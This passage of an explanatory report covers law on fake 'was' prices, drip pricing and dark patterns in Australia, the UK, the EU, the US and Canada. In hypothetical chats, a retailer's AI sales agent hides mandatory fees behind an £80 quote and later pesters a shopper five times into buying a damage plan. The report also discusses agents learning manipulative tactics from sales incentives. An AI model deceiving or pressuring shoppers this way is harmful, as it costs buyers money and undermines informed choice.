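The Federal Court of Australia considered a very similar case in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Coles Supermarkets Australia Pty Ltd* (2026). The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law, complained about 245 products in the "Down Down" promotion at Coles, the country's second-largest supermarket chain. Coles had typically sold each product at a stable price for a long time and then raised the price by at least 15%, usually for about four weeks. It then advertised a "Down Down" price that was lower than the temporary price but no lower than the original.

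Coles had a better defence than John Doe. Justice Michael O'Bryan accepted that suppliers had raised their own prices, that Coles had not picked an artificially high "was" price, and that customers had bought the goods in commercial volumes at that price. The only remaining dispute was about the length of time Coles had charged it.

The judge thought that very few shoppers would have a conscious belief about how long the higher price had lasted, but that they would intuitively sense that the discount was real. A real discount, in the judge's view, implies that the shop had ordinarily charged the earlier price for a reasonable period. With grocery prices fairly stable, 12 weeks would have been long enough, but four weeks were not. On 14 May 2026 the court found 13 of the 14 sample price tickets misleading.

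The twelve weeks came partly from Coles's internal policy, which required that long at the higher price until March 2022, when Coles relaxed it under pressure from its main competitor. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Discount Or Deception?* (2026), argues that the period reflects Coles's circumstances and is not a "hard and fast rule" for other sellers.

The date on Coles's tickets, as in "Was $6.50 June 2022", did not stop them from being misleading, because a month shows when a price applied but not for how long. The court did not find the fourteenth ticket (for dog food) misleading, because it had no "was" price. Coles was free to raise its price and then lower it part of the way, as long as it didn't present the result as a saving from the higher price.

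For the sofa, 20 days is shorter than the period that failed in Coles, and much shorter than the two months that another judge, in a 2008 case against the jeweller Prouds, thought would have been sufficient. Only two of the 42 people who have bought the sofa since day 100 paid 1,000, which could also count against the retailer. In its review of earlier cases, the Federal Court of Australia describes two against the jewellery chain Zamel's, which had offered most of the items at the higher price right up to the sale. The discounts were still false because customers had rarely or never paid that price. For some items, fewer than 10% of earlier sales were at or near it.

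A retailer cannot avoid these rules by leaving out the earlier price. In 2018 the online shop Kogan raised the prices of 621 products, in many cases by at least 10%, and the next day told customers that a code would take 10% off at checkout. Kogan argued that a discount code implied nothing about past prices, but the court disagreed because customers would expect a genuine reduction.

### Penalties and class actions

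The ACCC's *Bedding supplier Emma Sleep to pay a total of $15m in penalties* describes a clear case of false discounts in Australia. A mattress company showed a crossed-out higher price on all 74 of its products, but it had never sold 58 of them at that price. The court ordered penalties of A$15 million.

In September 2026, the camera and electronics retailer digiDirect paid A$99,000 under five infringement notices, according to *ACCC fines digiDirect $99,000 over misleading strikethrough discounts* (Rijo, 2026). One example was a keyboard on sale for A$149 beside a crossed-out price of A$229. The company had rarely advertised its discounted products at their crossed-out prices and had almost never sold them at those prices. Paying an infringement notice is not in itself an admission, but digiDirect also admitted misleading customers and gave an undertaking that the ACCC can enforce in court.

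Coles could face a much larger penalty. The maximum for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit from the conduct and, if that benefit can't be calculated, 30% of adjusted turnover during the breach (Bartier Perry, *When "Down Down" wasn't really down*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 the same judge also ruled against Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, over all 12 sample products in a similar case. The court will consider penalties for both chains in 2027. Fels, a former chair of the ACCC, predicts in *Woolworths misled shoppers. Hundreds of millions in fines could be next* (2026) that each could pay hundreds of millions, but both companies may still appeal.

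In the United States, much of the pressure comes from private class actions, which buyers' lawyers bring under state law, above all in California, using the FTC's Guides as a benchmark. Oliver, who advises businesses, wrote in March 2026 that specialist law firms were filing new pricing cases every day. Many retailers settle early to avoid the cost of a trial, so courts have done little to test the plaintiffs' theories, and the number of settlements is poor evidence of how many discounts were false.

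### The case for a fixed rule

The Coles litigation is a good argument for a fixed period. The ACCC sued in September 2024. The court sat for seven days, heard detailed evidence on 12 of the 245 products and gave a judgment of 523 paragraphs, largely to decide whether about four weeks at the higher price was long enough. Under the EU's rule, the court could have answered that simply by checking the price records. If Coles had held the higher price for 28 days, the 30 days before the promotion would have included two at the old price. Because the old price was no higher than the "Down Down" price, there would have been no reduction to advertise.

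The British government also thinks the present law is too hard to enforce. In August 2026 it announced plans to consult on an outright ban on fake "was" prices, invented discounts and misleading recommended prices (Prime Minister's Office, *PM starts roll out of 'everyday fixes' on the cost of living*, 2026). The ban would add these practices to the DMCC Act's list of banned practices, for which no one has to prove a likely effect on buyers.

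In November a committee of MPs called for an explicit ban on fake discounts before Black Friday 2027. Business Quarter's *MPs call for fake discount ban* (2026) reports that the committee cited an estimate that misleading pricing caused £10.6 billion in harm to consumers in the year to May 2024. That figure covers the whole economy and many practices besides false discounts.

The committee also had evidence from the consumer organisation Which?, which tracked 756 products at eight large retailers. Only 22% were cheaper on Black Friday 2025 than at every other time in the period it studied. This is useful for shoppers to know, but it does not show that the other 78% had false discounts. If a television normally costs £500, a Black Friday offer of "was £500, now £400" would be true even if the television had also cost £400 for a week in June.

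### Gaming the window and catching honest sales

A seller who knows the number of days can plan around it. In the EU, the sofa retailer only has to keep charging 1,000 for ten more days, and the 700 price will fall outside the 30-day period. At the recent rate, it would sell one sofa in those ten days instead of six or seven at 700, losing about 3,700 in revenue. Six extra buyers at 700 would make up for that, and "30% off" might well attract them. Coles would have had to wait only two more days.

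Requiring sellers to charge the higher price for longer makes it more expensive to plan around the rule, but customers pay part of that cost. After the Coles decision, Enciso's *Court finds Coles' Down Down discounts misleading* reported that experts expected supermarkets to keep prices higher for longer. Limiting the length of the sale can also discourage such planning. According to *Price reductions FAQs* from the CCPC, Ireland's consumer regulator, a shop that charged €100 for four weeks should advertise the reduction for no more than four weeks.

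Fixed periods can also restrict honest sellers. Suppose a shop charged 1,000 for a sofa all year, except for one day three weeks ago when it charged 600. Under the EU's rule, the shop cannot now announce a reduction to 700, although nearly every customer that year would have paid 1,000. The problem is worse for online shops that change prices daily, because one brief price cut sets the prior price for the next month. All these tests also assume that a product has one price at a time, which is no longer true if a sales agent quotes each buyer a different price.

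The judge in the Prouds case raised a related objection when the ACCC sought an order forbidding the jeweller to use "was" and "now" prices unless it had charged the higher price for the previous two months. The judge refused the order, partly because a retailer might avoid misleading anyone in other ways, such as by explaining the comparison. "We charged 1,000 until March, 700 in the spring sale and 1,000 again for the past three weeks" would mislead very few people. That explanation would be awkward to print on a shelf label, but an AI agent could easily give it in a chat.

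The EU keeps its general ban on misleading practices alongside the 30-day rule to deal with sellers who game the rule. A retailer that spends the 30 days asking a price nobody was likely to pay may still be presenting information deceptively when it advertises a discount from that price. The fixed rule makes simple cases easy to decide, but it still occasionally stops honest sellers from advertising a discount.

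Britain would have to make a similar choice even if it banned fake "was" prices, because the ban would need to define "fake". Australian courts can already find a price claim misleading without finding that it would have changed anyone's purchase, yet the Coles case still took 20 months to reach judgment. If Parliament bans false discounts but leaves courts to decide how long a genuine price must last, enforcers will no longer have to prove an effect on purchases, but they will still have to argue over how long the earlier price lasted, the issue that took up most of the argument in Coles.

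## When a price must include every mandatory fee

To decide whether "was £1,000" is false, a court has to examine months of past prices. A hidden fee is easier to prove.

In a hypothetical chat, a shopper asks an online retailer's AI agent about a lamp, and the agent says it costs £80. When the shopper is ready to pay, the agent adds a £12 service fee, which applies to every order, and £5 for delivery. Customers can't collect their orders, so nobody can buy the lamp for less than £97.

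### Which charges count

The agent used drip pricing, because its first price left out charges that every buyer must pay. If it had begun with "£80, plus a £12 service fee and £5 delivery", it would have used *partitioned pricing*, which means giving the parts of a price without the total. The shopper would have known every charge but would still have had to add them up, and do the same for every other lamp they compared.

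Under the CMA's price transparency guidance of November 2025, part of its *Unfair commercial practices* series, a charge is optional if the shopper can buy the product without it. Gift wrapping a lamp for £4 would therefore be an optional extra. A mandatory charge does not become optional because the seller calls it an extra service or waives it for people who pay for a membership. Sellers may also have to include a charge that most, but not all, buyers face. For example, an installer quoting for solar panels should include scaffolding if most roofs need it, and can lower the quote for a house that doesn't.

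The exception for totals that cannot be known in advance covers only uncertainty that comes from the nature of the product. For example, a shop cannot give the total price of a length of rope until the customer says how many metres to cut. The £12 service fee does not qualify, because the retailer chose the amount and adds it to everything it sells. Taylor Wessing's *CMA final price transparency guidance under the DMCCA* (2025) gives the similar example of a £2 booking fee per transaction, which a business can and must include.

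### Why late fees raise spending

Showing a fee late in the purchase can increase sales in several ways. The shopper may anchor on £80 and think of the rest as a small addition. By the time the fee appears, the shopper has chosen a lamp and typed in an address, and would have to do both again elsewhere. If other retailers hide fees too, the shopper can compare totals only by going nearly to the checkout on every site.

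People often keep their first choice even when changing it is easy. In *Consumer Reactions to Drip Pricing*, Shelle Santana, Steven Dallas and Vicki Morwitz (2020) found that people who saw fees late were more likely to pick the option with the lower starting price, even if it cost more in total. Many stayed with it after seeing the fees and being given a chance to switch.

The largest field experiment took place on StubHub, an American ticket resale website. In August 2015 the company showed half of its US visitors prices that included all fees from the start. The other half saw the fees, about 15% of the ticket price, only at the checkout. Both groups could choose from the same tickets at the same final prices. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results for several million users in *Price Salience and Product Choice*.

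| Outcome | Difference when fees appeared only at checkout |
|---|---|
| Spending per visitor over ten days | +20.6% |
| Chance of buying at least once | +14.1% |
| Spending per buyer | +5.4% |
| Chance of selecting a ticket from the list | +18.7% |
| Chance of paying after reaching the checkout | −44.6% |

Lower initial prices drew more people towards the checkout. Many left when they saw the full price, but enough stayed to raise sales overall.

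Buyers also chose more expensive seats. Someone who wants to spend $100 in total should choose a ticket listed at about $87, since the fee will add $13. If the fee is hidden, the same person may choose a $100 ticket and pay $115. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to such upgrades. The true share may be higher, because showing the fee late also brought in buyers of cheaper tickets, who lowered the average price.

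Experience gave visitors only limited protection, since showing fees late in the purchase raised spending by 15% among people who had visited the site at least ten times before, compared with about 22% among newer visitors. Buyers who saw the fees late were also slightly less likely than other buyers to abandon StubHub over the next year, so a seller that hides fees will not necessarily lose repeat business.

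The experiment gives less support to the idea that showing fees late stops people from searching. Visitors who saw the fees late went back to look at other listings more often, and were more likely to do so several times. Showing fees late seems to have made comparison harder without stopping it.

In an earlier experiment in 2012, StubHub randomly chose 33 of 99 soccer matches and included fees in their ticket prices from the start. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so this experiment alone is weaker evidence.

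In a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema, more people began a purchase when the cinema held back its surcharge for 3D films until the checkout, but more also dropped out, and the two effects cancelled. Blake and colleagues, who describe this study, note that leaving the site was just as easy on StubHub, where showing fees late had a large effect. The results may differ because cinema customers have usually already chosen a film, while StubHub visitors compare many seats at different prices. A shopper choosing between lamps is more like a StubHub visitor.

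Laboratory experiments have tested drip pricing with and without competition between sellers. In research for Britain's Office of Fair Trading in 2010, Steffen Huck and Brian Wallace had people shop at two simulated stores with computer-generated prices. Of the five sales techniques they tested, drip pricing and time-limited offers harmed shoppers most. In *Drip Pricing and Its Regulation* (2020), Alexander Rasch, Miriam Thöne and Tobias Wenzel had participants act as competing sellers. The sellers competed hard on the starting price but not on the later charge, and buyers did worse when they were unsure how large that charge could be.

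### Why competition may leave fees hidden

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson model a market in which an honest firm does not win its rivals' customers by advertising "no hidden fees". They call a price *shrouded* if the seller hides it from buyers who do not think to ask.

Suppose a hotel room costs £80 to provide, and hotels charge £20 for parking that costs them nothing. Six guests in ten don't think about parking until they arrive, and then pay. The other four know about the charge and avoid it by parking elsewhere for £5. If competition leaves the hotels with no profit, they will lower the room price by the average amount they collect for parking:

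room price = 80 − 0.6 × 20 = £68

At hotels that charge for parking, guests who are unaware of the fee pay £88 in total, while those who know about it pay £73, including £5 to park elsewhere. Another hotel charges £80 for a room with free parking. If it advertised its rivals' parking fees, guests who learned about them would pay less by staying with a rival and parking elsewhere than by switching hotels. The hotel would pay for the advertisement and gain no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

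More generally, if a share α of guests are unaware of a hidden fee F that costs e to avoid, aware guests prefer the hotel with the hidden fee whenever αF > e, because the unaware guests in effect subsidise their rooms. In the example, αF is £12 and e is £5, so the condition holds.

The lamp's service fee is different, because even a shopper who knows about it cannot avoid it. That shopper has no reason to favour the retailer that hides the fee, so a rival selling the same lamp for £95 in total would win the sale. But to shoppers who don't know about the fee, the rival's £95 looks more expensive than £80. If the rival pays for advertisements to explain the difference, every other honest retailer benefits too.

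StubHub's history shows the pressure on honest sellers. The company began including fees in its first price in January 2014, but after the 2015 experiment it moved the whole site back to showing them at the checkout. A law that binds all sellers reduces this pressure, because a retailer that shows £97 no longer has to compete with one that shows £80 for the same £97 purchase.

### The British ban

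According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, before April 2025 British enforcers could challenge drip pricing only as a misleading action or omission, so they had to show that it was likely to affect the average consumer's decision. Section 230 of the DMCC Act removed that requirement for invitations to purchase that omit the total price.

In one of the CMA's examples of drip pricing, a car hire company advertises a car for £60 and charges a £40 "pick-up fee" when the customer arrives. The company must include the fee in the advertised price, not just mention it in the terms and conditions, because nobody can use a hire car without picking it up.

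The Act also generally rules out partitioned pricing, so if the parts of a price are known, the seller has to add them up. The seller may still show a breakdown. For delivery charges, the CMA accepts a base price as the main figure if the total appears prominently below it. The lamp retailer's agent could therefore say "£97, including a £12 service fee and £5 delivery", but not "£80 plus a £12 service fee and £5 delivery" without giving the total.

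### British enforcement so far

The first drip pricing fine under the Act went to the company behind the AA and BSM driving schools, which charged a £3 booking fee for each online purchase. A new customer choosing a two-hour package saw a price of £70 on the selection page and the booking summary, and saw £73 only at payment. The CMA's *Final Infringement Notice* (2026) treats each of the three pages as a separate invitation to purchase, so the first two should also have shown the £73 total.

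On the day the CMA opened its investigation, the company began showing the fee separately on the earlier pages. This was still unlawful. New customers could book only one package at a time, so the company could have added £3 to the price from the start. It began doing so 17 days later.

To use its direct enforcement powers, the CMA had to show harm to the collective interests of consumers, but it could infer this from the number of people affected, about 90,000. It did not have to show that any learner would have booked elsewhere.

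The effect on consumers mattered more for the size of the fine. Learners had paid about £800,000 in booking fees, and the CMA rated the harm as moderate. It rated the company's culpability as high, because the CMA had published guidance against drip pricing two days before the law took effect. The CMA's penalty formula started from 15% of the AA group's £1.45 billion turnover, or £217.5 million, and a 5% reduction for cooperation lowered this to about £206.6 million. The CMA judged that figure disproportionate and cut it to £7 million, then applied a 40% discount for settling, which left a fine of £4.2 million. The company also had to offer refunds. The fine depended far more on the CMA's judgement than on its formula, so other sellers cannot use this case to predict their own fines with much confidence.

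In June 2026 the CMA fined StubHub UK £889,200 for adding mandatory delivery and service fees at the end of some ticket purchases. It also ordered refunds of more than £590,000 to 51,350 customers. StubHub blamed an isolated platform error, according to TLT's *DMCCA penalty #3*. A business whose AI agent sometimes leaves out a fee could offer the same explanation, but StubHub was fined despite it.

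The CMA's recent pricing fines cover more than hidden fees. It fined Marks Electrical £1.32 million for automatically opting customers into extra charges. Retail Times' *Why are online retailers being fined for unlawful sales tactics?* (2026) also reports fines for Wayfair, Appliances Direct and Gold's Gym. When the CMA opened those cases, only the one against Gold's Gym was about a mandatory fee, a one-off joining fee missing from the advertised cost of membership. The law firm Mills & Reeve lists the Wayfair case under time-limited sales, and the Appliances Direct case under both time-limited sales and default opt-ins. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that by mid-October the CMA had opened 20 investigations of all kinds under its new powers, settled seven and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines.

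Several cases remain open. In June the CMA began investigating whether Ryanair's terms made parents pay to sit with their young children. The airline soon dropped the charge, according to the law firm WSGR. In August the CMA opened drip pricing investigations into the ticket seller Trainline and the airline Virgin Atlantic (Norman, 2026, *Trainline and Virgin Atlantic face watchdog's 'drip pricing' probe*).

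The case against the ticket resale company viagogo may be the first to test the CMA's reading of the Act in court. On 19 November 2026 the CMA (2026) provisionally found that three viagogo websites had added mandatory costs, such as taxes and booking fees, late in the purchase. The company can still respond, and the CMA may yet decide that viagogo did nothing unlawful. Viagogo is the first business to reach this stage under the new powers without seeking to settle. A business that settles agrees not to appeal, so the earlier settlements gave the courts no chance to review the CMA's reading.

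### When a chat becomes an invitation to purchase

These rules apply to AI agents too, as the CMA (2026) repeated in November, so a retailer has to know which of its agent's messages must contain the total price.

An invitation to purchase must identify a product and its price, but it doesn't have to include a way to place an order. A poster in a train carriage or a text message can qualify.

The agent can therefore discuss the lamp's height and finish without giving a total, as long as it gives no price. If it says the brass lamp is £80, it makes an invitation to purchase and should state the price as £97. "Our reading lamps start at £60" probably counts too, because an invitation to purchase needs only minimal information. If the same charges apply, the true starting price is £77, and the retailer must have a reasonable number of lamps available at that price.

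Each later message that gives a price is likely to be a new invitation to purchase, like the successive pages on the AA's website. The agent cannot explain the service fee once and then go back to quoting £80. If it agrees to take £10 off, the new price is £87 including the fee, not £70.

If a shopper asks for something under £90 and the agent recommends the brass lamp without naming a price, the message may not be an invitation to purchase, but it could still be a misleading action because the lamp costs £97. The CMA gives a similar example of a shopper who filters baby clothes by size and sees prices that apply only to a smaller size.

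Limited space is unlikely to excuse a seller for leaving out the total price, since a single figure fits in almost any medium. The CMA also considers what else the seller chose to include, and an agent that writes two sentences praising a product's finish has room to state the full price.

Orders with several items are more complicated. Suppose the shopper also wants a £30 shade, and the service and delivery charges apply once per order. The lamp would cost £97 alone and the shade £47, but together they would cost £127 rather than £144 because the £17 in charges applies only once. On websites and apps, the CMA accepts an explanation of the delivery fees together with a running total that includes them, and it applies similar principles to per-transaction charges. In a chat, the agent could say that adding the shade would bring the order to £127, which would be more useful to the shopper than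 a separate price of £47 that counts the same £17 again.

### Before the agent knows the address

Delivery charges often depend on where the customer lives. Suppose the lamp retailer charges £5 for delivery to mainland Britain and £15 to the Scottish islands. Until the agent has an address, it cannot determine whether this shopper's total is £97 or £107.

The agent could ask for a postcode before giving any price, because without a price there is no invitation to purchase. It would then give the exact total in its first quote. But the shopper must give personal information and spend time before learning anything about cost, which may make it harder to leave without buying.

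Alternatively, the agent could say "£97 delivered to mainland Britain, or £107 to the Scottish islands". This gives a usable price and tells the islander how much more to expect. "£92 plus delivery" would be enough only if the agent gave the delivery rates just as prominently, normally in the same message. "£80 plus fees and delivery" would be worse, because the retailer already knows the £12 fee.

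On 2 November 2026, the CMA returned to this subject in an open letter to shops, marketplaces, comparison sites and search engines, published with its *Online retailers* (2026). According to Nordqvist's *UK competition regulator tells retailers to show mandatory delivery fees upfront* (2026), if buyers have to pay for delivery, a business should include the minimum delivery charge wherever it quotes a price. The charge is still mandatory when buyers can choose between standard and next-day delivery but must pay for either. The agent should include the cheaper option in its price until the shopper chooses the other.

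If the retailer offered free collection from a shop, delivery would normally be optional, so the agent could quote £92 and give the £5 delivery charge separately. But if the agent presented the lamp as something the retailer would deliver, the price should include the delivery charge.

A retailer cannot avoid the duty by making its charges unpredictable. The CMA considers that a compulsory delivery charge is not allowed if neither the seller nor the buyer can work it out in advance, because it depends on something the buyer cannot know or control. A fee that depended on which warehouse had the lamp would probably not be allowed for this reason.

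Once the shopper gives a postcode, the agent must quote the exact total. If the agent can see a signed-in customer's saved address, the retailer will struggle to argue that it could not calculate the delivery fee for the first quote.

### The same lamp in other countries

Other countries' rules differ on whether the first price must include delivery and on whether an enforcer must show that the omission was likely to matter. The table applies these rules to the same figures in local currency, assuming that delivery is compulsory and that the lamp's price already includes taxes.

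| Rules | Lowest first price the agent should give | Must the enforcer show a likely effect on buyers? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, DMCC Act | 97 | No |
| EU, Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | 92, with the 5 for delivery stated | Yes |
| US, Fees Rule | Lamps not covered; for an event ticket, 92 | No |
| US, Section 5 | No fixed rule | Yes, but the FTC presumes that cost matters |
| California | 92 | No |
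| Canada | 97 if delivery is a fixed charge | The false price must be material |

Under the EU's Directive, an invitation to purchase must include the price with taxes and any additional delivery charges. If the seller cannot reasonably calculate those charges in advance, it must say that they may apply. Leaving this information out is unlawful only if the omission is likely to affect the average consumer's decision, a condition that does not apply in Britain. In *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), a television company advertised its monthly charge prominently and a separate six-monthly charge much less so. The Court of Justice held that this could be misleading if it made the offer look cheaper than it was and was likely to change consumers' decisions. The EU is stricter about air fares, for which sellers must show the final price at all times.

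The American Fees Rule, which took effect in May 2025, covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging, although the FTC had originally proposed a rule for the whole economy. A business that shows a price must disclose the total, including mandatory fees, more prominently than almost any other price information. It can leave taxes and shipping out of that total but must disclose them before the customer agrees to pay. An $80 concert ticket with a $12 service fee would have to be shown as $92, while a $5 postage charge could be disclosed later.

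For other products, the FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act. In December 2025 the grocery delivery company Instacart agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle FTC allegations, including that it advertised "free delivery" while charging a mandatory service fee. The landlord Greystar also settled that month over allegations that its advertised prices left out mandatory fees. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner Live Nation, alleging among other things that they advertised ticket prices far below what buyers had to pay.

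Several states go further than the federal rule. Since July 2024, California has required most advertised prices to include all mandatory charges except taxes and reasonable shipping costs. Minnesota, Virginia and Massachusetts introduced their own broad rules in 2025. States can also use general consumer law, as Washington, D.C. did when its attorney general sued StubHub in August 2024 over hidden fees and manipulative design. Deceptive Design, a website that documents such practices, describes the case.

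Canada's law has explicitly covered drip pricing since June 2022. A price is false or misleading if fixed, mandatory charges prevent buyers from obtaining it, unless government imposes those charges on the buyer. That same month, the cinema chain Cineplex introduced a C$1.50 fee for booking online. Cineplex argued that customers could see the fee before they paid and could avoid it by buying at the cinema. The Competition Tribunal rejected this defence in September 2024. Anyone buying online without a membership that waived the fee had to pay it, and many customers would have had to scroll down the page to find it. The Tribunal ordered a penalty of about C$38.9 million, roughly what Cineplex had collected from the fee, and Cineplex appealed. Under the Tribunal's approach, an online retailer could not defend its agent's £80 quote by pointing out that the lamp cost £80 in a shop.

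### Objections to all-in pricing

A choice made with full prices shown from the start is better evidence of what buyers want than one made after fees appear at the checkout. On StubHub, many people accepted a total at the checkout that they would have turned down on the first page. By then they had put in effort that would be wasted if they left, and they had not seen rival tickets at their full prices. Sellers can object that drip pricing deceives nobody, because buyers see the full price before they pay and can leave. The German cinema study supports this objection, since late surcharges there did not change how many people bought.

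Another objection is that buyers may want to see fees separately, for example to know how much of a ticket price goes to the platform or how much of a bill is tax. This is a good reason to allow a breakdown, as the British rules do, but not to let sellers leave out the total.

The rules also do not limit the fees themselves. The lamp retailer could abolish its £12 fee and raise the lamp to £92, and the shopper would still pay £97. But shoppers could then see that a rival charging £95 was cheaper, which would give the retailer a reason to lower its price.

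The cost of changing a website seems a weak objection to including a fixed fee in the price. The AA took 17 days to start showing new customers a full price instead of a separate fee, and the CMA noted that the total took up no more space than the old price. Restaurants have argued more successfully for different treatment. Just before California's law took effect, legislators let them keep adding service charges as long as menus and advertisements clearly disclose them.

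The strongest objection concerns small items. If each order carries £17 in fixed charges, a £3 light bulb costs £20 bought alone, but ten cost £47. A retailer that had to display £20 beside every bulb would mislead a customer who planned to buy ten. A running total solves most of this problem once the customer has put something in the basket, but it does not help with the first price the customer sees. A printed advertisement can show only one figure or a short explanation, whereas a sales agent can ask how many bulbs the customer wants before it quotes a price.

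## Where informing a buyer ends and exploiting one begins

The rules on former prices and mandatory fees protect buyers who have a fact wrong or learn it too late. Other sales techniques work even on buyers who have all the facts. In another hypothetical chat, the lamp retailer's agent quotes the full £97 from the start, then offers a £15 plan that covers accidental damage. The shopper declines, but the agent keeps asking, and the shopper gives in at the fifth request. Everything the agent wrote was true, so an enforcer would need a ground other than deception.

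### How a true statement can exploit a buyer

The argument that such a technique can be unlawful has four premises:

1. it gives the buyer no useful information;
2. it predictably changes what buyers choose;
3. the seller uses it for that reason;
4. buyers cannot reasonably avoid its effect.

A seller who does all this profits from a predictable weakness in how people decide. The argument still needs a premise about harm, because a technique that steered people towards a better and cheaper lamp could meet all four conditions.

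The repeated requests fit the argument well. The shopper learned from the first offer that the plan existed and what it cost, but learned nothing new from the fifth. The retailer's only reason to keep asking is that some people give in. Whether the shopper could have avoided the pressure is less clear. Closing the chat would have ended it, but the shopper would then have had to restart the lamp purchase.

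A list price that is real but rarely paid is a harder case. Suppose a manufacturer recommends £1,000 for a sofa, but only one buyer in 20 pays that much. An agent that says "list price £1,000, our price £700" gives two accurate figures, but American law would probably still treat the comparison as deceptive because it implies that shops generally charge £1,000. Adding "but hardly anyone pays that" removes the false implication, though the £1,000 figure may still anchor the buyer's sense of what the sofa is worth. That effect may be small, since the evidence on willingness to pay suggests that numbers have little influence once people know they are uninformative.

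Sellers can also add a *decoy*, an option that few people are meant to choose but that makes another look better. In a test described in *Predictably Irrational*, Dan Ariely offered 100 students three subscriptions to The Economist: online only for $59, print only for $125, and both for $125. Sixteen chose online only, 84 chose both, and nobody chose print only. When Ariely removed the print-only option for another group, 68 chose online only. Average spending was about $114 with the decoy and $80 without it.

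Readers learn almost nothing from the decoy about which subscription suits them, and it has little purpose except to make the combined offer look generous. But the effect is unreliable. In a 2014 paper, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn tried 91 times to produce decoy effects, and only a small minority of the attempts succeeded. Readers can also protect themselves easily, because they can see all the options and their full prices. A law against decoys would have to ban a real product offered at a real price because too few people wanted it.

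A genuine discount in large type changes choices too, which is why sellers use it. But if the lamp really did cost £120 for months, the saving is useful information, and the large type only makes it easier to notice. An enforcer would have a better case if the agent put the saving in bold but mentioned a returns charge at the end of a long message. The complaint would then be about the charge, which the rules on misleading omissions already cover.

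The seller's purpose is hard to prove when an AI agent does the selling. A manager who writes a script with five requests has chosen to pester people, but an agent trained to increase sales may learn that repeated requests work without anyone at the retailer deciding to use them. If the law required proof of purpose, that retailer would escape liability. Neither Section 5 of the FTC Act nor the EU's general rules on unfair practices requires such proof, although evidence that a retailer tested a technique and kept it because it worked would strengthen a case.

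### What makes a technique manipulative

Much of the debate about these techniques concerns *dark patterns*, a term the British designer Harry Brignull coined in 2010. A dark pattern is an interface or conversation design that deceives or manipulates people into choices they would not otherwise make. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* reports that the European Commission has similarly described dark patterns as unfair practices in interface design that can change consumers' decisions.

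Dark patterns change people's decisions, but so does good information, such as learning that a lamp is too tall for the shelf. A changed decision is therefore not enough to identify a dark pattern. The definition depends on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers disagree about.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. This fits an agent that infers from a customer's messages that the customer is anxious and changes its sales pitch without saying so. It fits less well when an agent asks a shopper five times to buy a damage plan, since the requests are not hidden. Susser and his colleagues could reply that the shopper sees the requests but not how persistence affects the decision. That reply would make their definition much broader, because few people notice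 how advertisements affect them.

Cass Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* defines an influence as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection, whether or not it is secret. Wearing a shopper down would qualify, but so might pleasant music in a shop. The definition's scope depends on how much engagement is sufficient.

Robert Noggle argues that a person manipulates someone by trying to give them beliefs, desires or feelings that the manipulator thinks are inappropriate. On this account, a salesperson who stokes a customer's fear of a broken lamp to sell a damage plan is manipulating the customer if the salesperson thinks the plan is worthless, but not if they sincerely think every lamp needs one. Manipulation, like lying, then depends on what the speaker believes. This makes the account hard to apply to software, because nobody can readily establish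 the software's own view of the plan.

Michael Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence fits sales software better. In his account, a manipulator wants a certain result and does not care whether the method helps the other person see good reasons for it. A system that chooses its messages only by how many sales they produce would be manipulative in this sense, whatever its developers intended. The closest legal idea is professional diligence. But carelessness about a buyer's reasons does not always harm the buyer, and much ordinary advertising is careless in this way too.

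The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not define manipulation, but its general test covers practices that appreciably impair a consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The test does not cover a shopper who decides against a lamp after learning that it is too tall, because the information improved the decision.

### Experiments on dark patterns

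The best-known experiment used a product much like the damage plan. For their 2021 paper *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz told nearly 2,000 American adults that they were enrolled in a data protection plan, and asked whether they wanted to keep it. Some had a plain choice between accepting and declining. Others saw mild dark patterns, including an option marked "recommended" and a decline option that made them state that they did not want to protect their data. A third group also had to wait through screens of information and answer a confusing final question.

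| Design | Share who accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

The plan's price, $8.99 or $38.99 a month, made no significant difference. Only the aggressive design annoyed people, so a seller could use the mild one to more than double its sales without losing much goodwill. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild design. In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective.

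Nobody in these experiments paid for a plan, and some of the designs both confused and pressured people. The results are strong evidence that such designs change choices, but they don't show how much truthful pressure alone would change them.

In a larger study for the European Commission, published in 2022, researchers found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the popular websites and apps they examined. In their experiment with more than 7,000 people in six countries, about 51% of vulnerable consumers who faced dark patterns made choices that did not match their preferences, compared with 47% of average consumers. This small difference suggests that a law protecting only vulnerable people would miss most of the harm.

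*Dark Patterns and Consumer Vulnerability*, a 2025 paper by Amit Zac and colleagues, found that people in every group were susceptible to dark patterns, and that age, income and education only weakly predicted who was most at risk. Dark patterns worked less well when people had to take a separate step to pay. An AI agent that already has a customer's card details removes that step, so its customers may be easier to pressure.

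### Truthful pressure under American law

When a seller pressures a buyer but tells the truth, American law can prohibit the pressure only as an unfair practice. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said it acts when sellers unreasonably create, or take advantage of, an obstacle to consumers' free decisions. Its examples were extreme. One seller took a customer's furnace apart and refused to reassemble it, and others sold fraudulent cures to people with cancer.

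In a case against the retailer over the damage plan, the FTC could probably meet most of the statutory test for unfairness. It can treat small losses as substantial injury if they affect many people, and a fifth request has no obvious benefit to buyers. The main difficulty would be showing that shoppers could not reasonably avoid the injury, because the retailer can argue that a shopper who has declined four times can decline a fifth.

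The FTC would have an even weaker case against a decoy or an honestly explained list price. Buyers can ignore both, and it would be hard to prove how much extra anyone paid.

### Undue influence in the EU and the UK

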